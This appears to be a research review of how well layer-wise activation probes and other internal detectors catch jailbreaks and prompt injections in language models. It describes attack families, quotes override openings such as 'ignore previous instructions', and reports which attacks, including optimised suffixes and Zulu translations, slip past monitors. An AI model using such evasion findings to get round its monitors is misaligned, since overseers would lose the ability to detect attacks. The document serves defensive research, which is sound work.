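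The evidence is most direct for low-level shifts, because Guglielmo and Masana compared corrupted and ordinary images from the same dataset, which keeps the subject matter the same. But their layer-by-layer curve averages many corruptions in one type of network, and the energy score may suit some layers better than others. New classes separate in late layers only on average, and Abdelzad and colleagues found separation in earlier layers with a different detector. None of these studies measured adversarial, corrupted and new-class images at every layer of the same network with the same kind of detector.

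The explanation for FGSM also needs a harder test. Metzen and colleagues trained their detectors to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, but included no clean images with harmless noise of the same size. A detector on an early layer would therefore have done well even if it detected only a faint texture. Researchers could add such noise to clean images and check at each depth whether the detector still distinguishes them from attacked images. This would show whether it responds to the pixel pattern or to the coming misclassification.

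## Where separation begins in language models

Unlike an adversarial image, a jailbreak has no exact clean counterpart, so most studies of depth in language models compare one group of prompts with another. Their results disagree. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng et al., 2024) lists earlier papers that place the most important layers near the start of the network, in the middle or near the end. It also cites one paper that describes a gradual change from layer to layer and another that describes an abrupt one.

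Some of the disagreement arises because studies compare different kinds of prompts. Comparing plain harmful requests with harmless ones can show where the content of a request becomes readable. When studies compare jailbreaks with harmless prompts, the results also include the effects of the attack's wording. Isolating the attack technique requires comparing jailbreaks with the same harmful requests in plain form, but few layer curves are based on that comparison.

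### Separation in the first few layers

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, argue for early separation. At each layer, they stacked the activations of many prompts into a three-dimensional array $\mathcal{X}$, with one axis for prompts, one for token positions and one for the entries of each activation. They then approximated the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

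$$\mathcal{X} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_r \circ b_r \circ c_r.$$

Each pattern is the product of three lists. The list $a_r$ holds the pattern's strength in each prompt, $b_r$ its strength at each position and $c_r$ its strength in each entry of the activation. Each prompt therefore has 20 values, one from each $a_r$, which a small classifier uses to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis trained a separate classifier for each layer and scored it by F1, which combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

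Kadali and Papalexakis tested eight models, including three without instruction training and one, Mamba, that doesn't use attention. F1 was already high in the early layers, and in Mamba it kept rising with depth. They take this to suggest that the models encode adversarial intent shortly after the embedding layer.

The scores don't establish that intent causes the early separation. The jailbreaks mostly assign the model a persona, set up a role-play or tell it to ignore its safety rules, which gives them a distinctive vocabulary. They may also be longer than the harmless prompts. The array needs the same number of positions for every prompt, so shorter prompts are presumably padded, and some of the 20 patterns could reflect prompt length. Without a text-only baseline, it's unclear how much of the early separation could be reproduced from the text alone.

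Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, controlled the wording better. They had GPT-5 turn each harmful request into a harmless one with a similar structure and tone. They then averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens in Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model, and estimated how far apart the groups were at each layer. For groups $A$ and $C$ with $N$ and $M$ prompts, the estimate is

$$\hat{D}(A \,\|\, C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(d \log\frac{\nu_i}{\rho_i} + \log\frac{M}{N-1}\right).$$

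Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from a prompt in $A$ to one of its nearest neighbours in the same group, $\nu_i$ is the corresponding distance to group $C$, and $d$ is the number of entries in the activation. If the groups are thoroughly mixed, the two distances are similar and the estimate is close to zero. Lin and colleagues averaged the estimates in both directions.

For both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks made with AutoDAN, the divergence peaked at the third and fourth layers, then fell. But the formula multiplies small differences by $d$, which is 4,096 in this model. If prompts are on average only 1% further from the other group than from their own, the first term is about 41. So a high divergence can come from a slight but consistent difference that a classifier might not detect.

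The detection results show this problem clearly. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The test set had equal numbers of each, so random guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| What the classifier reads | AutoDAN | Adaptive Attack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, hidden state | 49% | 56% | 75% |
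| Fourth layer, hidden state | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Fourth layer, two vectors inside the MLP | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| The same two vectors, with unusual tokens given less weight | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The classifier caught no AutoDAN prompts when it used the hidden state from the fourth layer, where divergence was near its peak. At the same layer, it did much better on CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a coding task.

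The large improvement came from reading the layer's MLP at an earlier step. The MLP computes two vectors and multiplies them entry by entry, so one gates the other. Lin and colleagues found that the entries that responded most to harmful requests in one vector matched those in the other no more often than chance. The multiplication may therefore weaken the signal, and they suggest this as a reason why divergence falls in deeper layers.

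However, they didn't test the same two vectors at other layers, so the results don't show that the fourth layer is the best place for a detector. The harmless test prompts also had no jailbreak templates around them, so some of the accuracy could come from a reaction to the template, even though the classifier's training data contained no templates.

### A test that skips layers

Kadali and Papalexakis measured separation and also tested whether skipping layers could stop a jailbreak. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal behaviour removed, so that any improvement wouldn't come from the model's own safety training. For each prompt, they skipped every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability of roughly 70% or higher.

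Skipping the selected layers entirely blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention part of those layers blocked 61 jailbreaks and left 92 answers intact.

Truncated, repetitive or incoherent answers to jailbreaks counted as blocks, as did refusals. Skipping layers can easily damage a model's output, so the test needs a comparison that skips the same number of randomly chosen layers. It also needs the jailbreaks' success rate without any skipping, since some of the 78 might have failed anyway. Kadali and Papalexakis report neither. The 94 intact answers may mostly show that harmless prompts triggered few skips, not that the model works well without those layers.

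The test prompts were also closely related to the training prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis kept the two sets separate but drew the jailbreaks in both from the same public collection. Neither set included optimised suffixes or other attacks produced by automated search.

Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were persona prompts that repeated their instructions throughout the text. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that an attack could also evade detection by spreading its influence over several layers without pushing any of them past the threshold. They warn that good separation at a layer isn't evidence that the layer causes the jailbreak. Their layer-skipping test doesn't identify the cause either, because they don't report which layers the model skipped.

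Replacing activations at chosen layers gives better causal evidence. Hu and colleagues did this for refusal and Wen and colleagues did it for prompt injection, and both found the strongest effects in the middle layers or later. A model could easily contain readable information about a prompt many layers before that information affects its answer.

### Uncertainty in the middle layers

*What Intermediate Layers Know* is the most detailed argument for the middle of the network. It uses a technique called the logit lens, which asks what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. A language model normally converts only its last activation into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion, a matrix $W_U$, to an earlier activation:

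$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U h_t^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad H_t^{(\ell)} = -\sum_v p_t^{(\ell)}(v)\,\log p_t^{(\ell)}(v).$$

The entropy $H_t^{(\ell)}$ is high when the prediction at token $t$ is spread over many possible next tokens and low when it favours a few. The main score, monotonicity, tracks how this uncertainty changes along the prompt. It is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down and the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, entropy falls in three of the four steps and the score is 0.75.

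The typical direction was down for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B but up for Gemma-7b, so someone has to set it for each model. To see whether entropy rises or falls along the prompt, the study also used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of tokens, not just neighbours.

The table gives the average AUROC over six pairs of harmful and harmless datasets. The depths are approximate because the models have different numbers of layers.

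| Relative depth | Llama, monotonicity | Llama, rank correlation | Qwen3, monotonicity | Gemma, monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.577 | 0.593 | 0.750 | 0.545 |
| 12% | 0.931 | 0.604 | 0.707 | 0.590 |
| 26% | 0.936 | 0.622 | 0.931 | 0.660 |
| 41% | 0.926 | 0.600 | 0.936 | 0.680 |
| 54% | 0.936 | 0.651 | 0.935 | 0.730 |
| 69% | 0.941 | 0.798 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| 82% | 0.947 | 0.842 | 0.944 | 0.695 |
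| 97% | 0.865 | 0.724 | 0.929 | 0.656 |

(The paper's shorter summary gives lower figures in two places, 0.690 for Qwen3 at layer 0 and 0.567 for Gemma at the last layer.)

The paper emphasises the scores at 69% depth, the best position on average. But the monotonicity score had almost reached its maximum by 12% depth on Llama and by 28% on Qwen3, and it then stayed nearly level for more than half the network on both. Only Gemma's score rose gradually to a peak in the later middle layers. Qwen3's score fell by just 0.012 between 69% depth and the last layer, so the claim that the signal fades near the output hardly applies to that model. The average entropy of a prompt, which ignores token order, was most informative at the end of the network. Its AUROC on Llama rose from 0.663 at 69% depth to 0.912 at the last layer.

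The two Llama columns come from the same prompts and entropies, but monotonicity rises before 12% depth, while the rank correlation rises only after about 53%. The apparent onset therefore depends heavily on how a researcher summarises the activations.

A simple property of the prompts may also explain much of the early rise on Llama. At layer 0, the highest entropy of any single token separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.930. The network has had little or no chance to combine tokens by then, so this score probably reflects vocabulary or length. A longer prompt has more chances to contain a token with high entropy. Llama's monotonicity score never exceeds that figure by more than 0.017, so little of its performance clearly requires deeper processing. The evidence for deeper processing is better on Qwen3, where the same layer-0 measure reached only 0.819. The study includes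 no classifier based on words or length and leaves that comparison to future work.

The harmless prompts in these tests came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary assistant conversations, and from the harmless part of WildJailbreak. When the researchers replaced them with the hard negatives from JailbreakBench, the average AUROC for monotonicity at 69% depth fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen3 and 0.436 on Gemma. These values are below 0.5, so the new harmless prompts usually scored as more harmful than the harmful ones.

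Some labels are debatable. For example, one prompt labelled harmless asks for an email that gets a user to enter login details. However, wrong labels alone would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. On Llama, the AUROC against the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT was 0.090, so the measure separated the two groups very well but in the wrong order. *What Intermediate Layers Know* concludes that the signal follows a prompt's structure, not its harmfulness.

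The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which mostly contain plain harmful requests, although the paper's title refers to jailbreaks. The layer curves therefore reflect the wording of harmful requests more than attempts to disguise them.

### Overlap in a projection

Gao and colleagues argue that earlier studies, typically based on about 100 prompts, made the separation look too clean. This seems incompatible with the success of linear probes. Their collection has 20,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, 8,556 plain harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreaks made by seven methods. They recorded the last-token activation of every prompt at each of the 32 layers of Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and plotted the activations using multidimensional scaling, which reduces them to a few dimensions while preserving the distances between them as closely as possible.

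Gao and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in most layers and concluded that no linear boundary separates the two. But Wang and colleagues' linear probes separated them almost perfectly, even at the first layer. Both studies took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, so the harmless data can't explain the conflict. The models and harmful prompts differed, but the difference in method is the likelier explanation.

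A projection can hide a boundary that exists in the full activation. Suppose the means of two groups differ by 4 units along one direction, and each group has a standard deviation of 1 along it. A linear probe along that direction would have an AUROC of about 0.998. If both groups also vary by 10 units in two other directions, a two-dimensional plot that preserves the largest distances will mostly show those directions, and the groups will appear completely mixed. Vicuna-7B's activations have 4,096 entries, so such a plot can leave out many directions that might separate the groups.

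The warning about small samples is still sound. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can split almost any set of 4,097 points into any two groups, even randomly assigned ones. Perfect separation of 100 training prompts is therefore meaningless, and only accuracy on held-out prompts is evidence of a real difference. A linear probe trained on part of Gao and colleagues' collection and tested on the rest would settle the disagreement, but they don't report one.

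They did make one measurement without a projection. At each layer, they drew a ball around the centre of the activations from plain harmful requests, large enough to contain 80% of them. Fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell inside, so the jailbreak activations did shift away from those of plain harmful requests. The shift may partly reflect the data, since all the jailbreaks started from AdvBench requests while the plain requests came from several collections.

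According to Gao and colleagues, the shift begins in the low layers and is largest in the low and middle ones. To test how much each layer matters, they pushed activations in random directions and counted how often the model still refused harmful requests. In the low layers, a shorter push was enough to stop the refusals. At layer 0, refusals dropped most sharply as the push grew from 10 to 20 units.

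This doesn't necessarily mean early layers have a more fragile safety mechanism. Activations tend to grow with depth, so a push of 10 units is a smaller relative change in a later layer. An early push also passes through more layers, which can amplify it. The study counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a model too disrupted to answer coherently would count as jailbroken.

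Gao and colleagues also built a defence that limits extreme activations at a few layers, which an automatic search selects. The search chose layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama-2, which they take as further evidence that the low and middle layers are important. But the search started with layers 2 and 12 switched on and rewarded solutions that used few layers, so its choices are weak evidence that those layers are special. On Vicuna-7B, the defence raised the refusal rate from 4% to 100% against optimised suffixes, but only from 6% to 44% against AutoDAN. Limiting activations at those layers can therefore change behaviour, but these results don't establish where the attacks first become detectable.

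### Layer curves against two kinds of harmless prompts

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, provide a direct test of how much a layer curve depends on the harmless data. They measure how widely each token spreads its attention over the tokens before it. If $p_i$ is the share of attention given to token $i$ and there are $K$ tokens to choose from, the normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i.$$

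The value is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when every token receives an equal share. For each layer, Dang and colleagues average it over a set of tokens and over attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention.

One study compared harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench with school mathematics problems from GSM8K in nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The AUROC for separating the two sets peaked close to 1, mostly in the early to middle layers. Models in the same family tended to peak at similar relative depths, but no single depth was best for all nine models.

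Math problems are very easy to tell from requests for something dangerous. When Dang and colleagues replaced the GSM8K math problems with Harmless Instructions, the AUROC fell in many layers. They repeated the comparison on ten models, adding JailbreakBench to the harmful datasets HarmBench and AdvBench. For HarmBench, the AUROC stayed close to 0.5 in many Llama and Qwen layers. For AdvBench on Llama-3.1-8B, it declined through the intermediate layers and recovered later, almost the opposite of the pattern against GSM8K. For JailbreakBench on Qwen3-14B, it was below 0.5 over much of the network.

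Both comparisons used the same models and harmful requests, so the early-to-middle peak must depend on the mathematics problems. A peak against one harmless dataset therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of the model. These curves don't rule out early separation in general, because the activations may contain information about harm that attention entropy misses.

Dang and colleagues also tested monitors on real jailbreaks in three models, using seven attack methods and, for comparison, harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Each monitor read one layer, which for Qwen2.5-7B was the last of 28. Attention entropy flagged an average of 36% of the jailbreak prompts before the first word of the answer. By step 32 of generation it had flagged 75%, with false alarms on about 5% of the harmless prompts. Much of the evidence from attention entropy therefore appeared after the model had begun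 to answer, whichever layer is best to monitor.

### The studies compared

The table lists the studies roughly from the earliest reported depth to the latest. It includes the test by Abdelnabi and colleagues in which the harmless passages contained the same questions as the attacks, because few other layer comparisons match the wording so closely.

| Study | Models | Prompts compared | Tokens read | Measure | Reported depth |
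|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | AutoDAN jailbreaks, harmful requests and matched harmless requests | average of all tokens | estimated divergence | peak at layers 3–4 of 32 |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | eight models | persona and role-play jailbreaks; general harmless prompts | all positions | F1 of a classifier | onset in early layers |
| Gao and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | seven kinds of jailbreak, harmful requests and Alpaca | last token | projection | onset in low layers, largest shift in low and middle layers |
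| Dang and colleagues | nine models | harmful requests and mathematics problems | average over a set of tokens | AUROC of attention entropy | peak in early to middle layers |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Phi-3 3.8B | injected questions and the same questions as prose | last token | AUROC of a linear probe | onset between layers 7 and 15 |
| *What Intermediate Layers Know* | three models | harmful requests and ordinary harmless prompts | all tokens in order | AUROC of entropy trend | best average near 69% depth, but onset by 12% on Llama and 28% on Qwen3 |

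Most results showing early separation come from comparisons in which the two groups also differ in wording, topic or length. The main exception is Lin and colleagues' comparison of matched requests, but detectors using the ordinary hidden state at the layers where those requests diverged most performed poorly on AutoDAN. Claims that models recognise an attack within the first few layers therefore have little support so far.

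Studies with closer controls or a more specific measure suggest that separation begins later. Abdelnabi and colleagues use a probe to place the onset between layers 7 and 15 of 32, and the harm-direction signal in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* begins at about layer 8 of 32. It is therefore plausible that separation begins between about a fifth and a half of the way through the network, but these studies cover only a few models and concern harmful content or injected instructions.

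The layer where separation begins is less certain for jailbreak techniques, because none of the studies in the table compared harmful and harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates at every layer. Making this comparison with several templates would also show whether separation begins at the same layer for different attacks.

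## Whether detectors catch attack types they were not built on

Developers choose a detector's layer, threshold and training examples using the attacks they already have, but attackers keep finding new ones. Researchers have tested detectors on progressively less familiar data: new prompts made with a known attack, new attacks within the same dataset, whole new datasets, and prompts from real users. Detectors do almost perfectly on the easier tests. In the hardest test, four detectors that use a model's internals each caught less than half of the attacks on average, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

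### New prompts and new templates

*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) includes a typical easy test, in which the training and test sets contain different underlying requests but the same jailbreak methods. The researchers trained probes at all 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B and tested them under 25 new dates to see whether changing the date in a chatbot's instructions would disrupt a monitor. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, the probes in the second half of the network missed at most 0.3% of 1,008 jailbreaks on any date. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) includes a slightly harder test of a detector called FrameShield, using attacks with harmful goals that were missing from its calibration data. FrameShield's performance fell only slightly for most models.

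Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, changed the wording of the attack itself. Their detector looks for prompt injections and reads attention instead of hidden states. At the last token of the input, each attention head in each layer divides its attention over the whole input. If $S_{\text{ins}}$ is the share that goes to the developer's instructions and $S_{\text{data}}$ the share that goes to the outside text, the head's score is

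$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon},$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A head that gives 30% of its attention to the instructions, 10% to the outside text and the rest to formatting tokens scores 0.75. An injected command tends to draw some heads towards the outside text, which lowers their scores. A linear probe combines the scores, with a penalty that removes most heads. For Qwen3-8B it kept only about ten heads per task, and these could come from any layer.

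Qin and colleagues sorted injections into six types and trained a separate probe on each. Every probe separated all six types from clean inputs with an AUROC of 1.000, in four combinations of task and prompt design.

The six types are less varied than this suggests, because they differ mainly in how the injection opens. The openings include an instruction to ignore previous instructions, a false claim that the task is already complete, and a claim to come from an administrator. Nearly all the templates then contain the words "Your entire response must be exactly", followed by a phrase from a single shared list. Every injection also comes after the ordinary text and ends with the same command to output nothing else, so a probe that recognised only this ending would transfer perfectly between types. The clean inputs were ordinary sentences and passages, so the test also lacked the matched negatives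 that exposed shortcuts in the agent probes.

Since AUROC was perfect in every case, Qin and colleagues also compared log-loss, which penalises a probe for giving the correct label a low probability. Probes trained on one attack type had losses of about 0.15 to 0.27, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of 76% to 86%. A probe trained on all six types had a loss of 0.03 to 0.04, equivalent to 96% or 97%, so Qin and colleagues recommend training on a mixture. However, the mixed probe had roughly six times as many attack examples, so the improvement may come from the extra examples rather than their variety.

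BASIS has a second probe, which predicts whether the model will obey the injection. Qin and colleagues ran the transfer test only on the first probe, which detects an injection's presence, so it is unknown whether the second works on new templates. Predicting obedience is harder than detecting an injection, and on Qwen3-8B it typically took 100 to 300 heads. In one example from Mistral-Nemo, the heads that revealed an injection were mostly in shallow layers, while those that predicted obedience were mostly in the middle and deep ones. Across six models, the second probe predicted obedience with an average AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.707 for the first probe's score. A reliable prediction would avoid many unnecessary refusals, since Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 injections even with the plainest prompt for one task.

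*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports similar success for AdvGuard, a detector of prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. In each test, the researchers trained AdvGuard on three of four attack families, and it caught at least 99.9% of attacks from the fourth with no false alarms. However, all four families have the same goal, and the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same pool.

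### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin tested whether a linear probe could detect malicious prompts from datasets it was not trained on. Fomin used 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that had the same setup. They cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary chat and email. Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Ordinary cross-validation mixes the datasets before splitting them, so the training data contains prompts closely resembling every test prompt.

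| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Ordinary cross-validation therefore overstates AUROC by roughly 0.08 to 0.17. Part of this gap may come from how Fomin calculated the held-out AUROC, which pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. A score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. But accuracy, calculated for each dataset separately, was also lower when the whole dataset was missing from training, by 1 to 25 percentage points on six datasets with official test sets.

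A probe can gain accuracy by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, because eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from Llama's final-layer activation 89% of the time. But this doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy on held-out datasets, since holding out the dataset still lowered accuracy by an average of 12.5 points among five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

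The type of attack did not reliably predict whether the probe would catch it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench, although both consist mainly of direct harmful requests. Fomin also held out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on prompt injections was 61.6% when training included no injections and 62.3% when only the tested dataset was missing, so training on one injection dataset did little to help with another. For jailbreaks, the figures were 69.8% and 70.8%. Direct harmful requests were an exception, as accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both AdvBench and HarmBench were missing.

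The best layer also depended on which dataset was left out of training. The table shows probe accuracy at five of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, which are numbered from 0 to 31.

| Dataset held out | Layer 19 | Layer 23 | Layer 25 | Layer 27 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (injections in emails, code and tables) | 7.4% | 7.9% | 14.2% | 59.9% | 63.1% |
| LLMail (injections in emails) | 58.4% | 56.4% | 72.1% | 84.0% | 71.4% |
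| InjecAgent (injections in tool outputs) | 88.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 63.4% | 72.8% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 79.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 80.8% | 79.3% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.6% |
| HarmBench | 45.5% | 43.0% | 44.5% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| All datasets, weighted by size | 71.6% | 71.9% | 74.2% | 82.3% | 81.8% |

The average rises by about 10 points between layers 19 and 31, but about 8 of those points come from BIPIA, which contains a seventh of all the prompts, so the rise is limited evidence for reading the end of the network. The layer hardly matters for WildJailbreak and HarmBench. The choice of token can matter more. At layer 31, reading the last token of the formatted prompt instead of the last token of the user's message raised accuracy on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%.

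These patterns don't carry over reliably to other models either. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 99% of InjecAgent, but its counterpart on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it. On the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, a probe at layer 50 caught 29% and one at the last layer caught 65%.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. One remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail but fell by 34 on InjecAgent, so those directions apparently also contained useful information about attacks. A simpler detector, based on distances from the average malicious and average harmless activations, scored 76.0% overall, compared with 81.8% for the linear probe. But Sim and Park found that class averages worked better than linear boundaries on their hard datasets,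 so neither method is reliably better on unfamiliar data.

At a 3% false alarm rate, the held-out Llama probe caught 60% of injections and 56% of jailbreaks, compared with 27% and 29% for LlamaGuard, Meta's text classifier for harmful conversations. LlamaGuard caught more plain harmful requests (97% to 64%). At a 0.4% false alarm rate, PromptGuard 2, a much smaller text classifier, beat the probe on jailbreaks (49% to 20%), injections (37% to 21%) and password extraction (100% to 12%). Some of these public prompts may have resembled the text classifiers' training data, so the comparison could favour them.

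### Asking the model to classify the prompt

A probe might generalise better if the model produced a clearer signal. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, Elad David and Max Fomin append a short instruction to the user's message that tells the model to begin its response by labelling the input malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction and answers the original message, so the user sees no difference.

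They tested the idea on 13 datasets, again holding out one at a time. Nine contain malicious prompts, which they compared with a shared pool of harmless prompts. They also tried an instruction to give the label "A" or "B", with neither label defined. The table gives averages over the nine datasets.

| Model | AUROC: no instruction | "A" or "B" | Malicious or benign | Caught at 1% false alarms: no instruction | "A" or "B" | Malicious or benign |
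|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.934 | 0.936 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 18% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 30% | 34% | 35% |

The gain in AUROC is at most about 0.04, and the meaningless labels produce nearly all of it. David and Fomin conclude that asking the model to classify improves the ranking, whatever the classes are. Asking it only to read the message carefully had little effect on Llama's average. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, naming the real classes helped much more than "A" or "B" on Llama. Detection rates are noisy at such a strict threshold, but the named classes did better on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma.

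The probes still miss some attacks, which the averages don't show. With the malicious-or-benign instruction and a 1% false alarm rate, the Gemma probe caught 3.8% of the password-extraction prompts in Mosscap. The Qwen probe caught 0.5%, down from 14.9% without the instruction.

David and Fomin checked whether the gain depended on the layer. On Gemma it was 0.031 at layer 40 and 0.032 at layer 47, and on Qwen it was close to zero at both layers they tried. They take this as evidence that the exact layer doesn't matter, but they tested only late layers. They describe their layers as about two thirds of the way through each model, but the layer they used for Llama is its last.

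Their results for probes that pool over all tokens, as some production probes do, also weaken the conclusion. On Gemma, instructions raised the average AUROC of four such probes by 0.015 to 0.045 at layer 47, but by less than 0.01 at layer 40. Without any instruction, the probes at layer 40 came within 0.002 of the best result at layer 47 or exceeded it. Moving seven layers earlier was therefore about as useful as adding the best instruction.

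### Twelve attack families and real users

All the harmless prompts in these tests came from research datasets. Tehabsim and colleagues instead used prompts that people had typed into real chatbots, taken from the ToxicChat and WildChat collections. They tested four internal detectors on 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. None of the detectors had been trained on jailbreaks, so all twelve attack families were new to them. However, many of the underlying harmful requests came from AdvBench, which also supplied some of the reference examples.

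The linear probe uses activations from the single layer that worked best in cross-validation on 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. *HiddenDetect* (2025) introduced a detector that measures how closely the last token's activations match a direction associated with refusal. Tehabsim and colleagues applied this detector to a fixed range of layers, 16 to 29. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those from known safe and unsafe prompts. Gradients describe how changing each of the model's weights would affect its output.

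MTK follows a prompt through a sequence of layers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They argue against relying on a fixed "safety layer" because the most informative layers vary between models and even between prompts. At each layer, MTK sorts its reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt. It then finds the $k$ nearest benign references and computes

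$$r_\ell = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j,$$

where $m_j$ is the number of malicious references that are closer than the $j$-th benign one. Suppose $k = 3$ and the nearest references, in order, are benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious and benign. The three counts are 0, 1 and 3, so the score is $2 + 4/3$, or about 3.3. This is simply the average position of the three benign references, which are first, third and sixth in the list. With no malicious references among them, the score would be 2.

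The scores from successive layers form a curve. MTK trains an isolation forest, a type of outlier detector, on the curves of benign prompts and flags any prompt whose curve looks unusual. Zhang and colleagues expect a jailbreak to start near malicious references and drift towards benign ones. But a curve can also be unusual because the prompt has too few malicious references nearby, so the outlier score doesn't measure maliciousness directly.

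Zhang and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks on Llama-2 and a detection rate of 95% at 5% false alarms, using harmless prompts from both Dolly's curated instructions and ToxicChat. Tehabsim and colleagues obtained a similar result on one of these attacks, catching 92.9% with about 5% false alarms on Dolly. With thresholds set on Dolly, however, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real users. The linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of these prompts, GradSafe 8% to 30% and HiddenDetect 3% to 10%.

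They then set new thresholds using real prompts. This brought false alarms close to the target but lowered detection. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The next table gives average detection over the twelve families with these thresholds, at targets of 1% and 5% false alarms. It includes a text filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

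| Detector | What it reads | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | one layer | 36.3%, 70.5% | 41.6%, 68.3% | 28.6%, 50.6% | 18.8%, 40.3% |
| HiddenDetect | layers 16–29 | 7.9%, 48.8% | 1.2%, 8.5% | 0.8%, 9.4% | 26.8%, 52.9% |
| MTK | a sequence of layers | 12.5%, 57.0% | 17.4%, 74.2% | 16.0%, 60.8% | 36.9%, 55.4% |
| GradSafe | gradients | 22.0%, 69.7% | 20.0%, 64.6% | 17.8%, 35.0% | 21.3%, 41.0% |
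| Perplexity filter | text only | 17.1%, 25.2% | 16.0%, 23.3% | 12.3%, 21.3% | 8.5%, 12.1% |

No internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks at the stricter 1% setting. Of the four, the single-layer probe did best at 1% on every model except Vicuna, while MTK did best at 5% on every model except Llama-2. A developer who compared detectors only at 5% could therefore choose one that catches far fewer attacks at 1%. The table isn't a fair ranking of the original methods, because HiddenDetect's results, and GradSafe's on three of the models, come from adapted versions.

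Averages also hide attacks that detectors almost always miss. SAA, a family of attacks that append an optimised suffix, had an AUROC of 0.918 with MTK on Llama-3, but at the 5% setting MTK caught only 0.2% of SAA prompts. These prompts typically scored higher than most harmless prompts, but lower than the few harmless prompts that set the threshold.

The original SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues attached the suffixes to 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 0.7% on Llama-3. It caught 96.9% of the same requests without the suffix, so the suffix caused the misses. At the 5% setting, 9 of the 16 combinations of detector and model had at least one attack family other than SAA with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. In eight of those nine, requests translated into Zulu were one such family.

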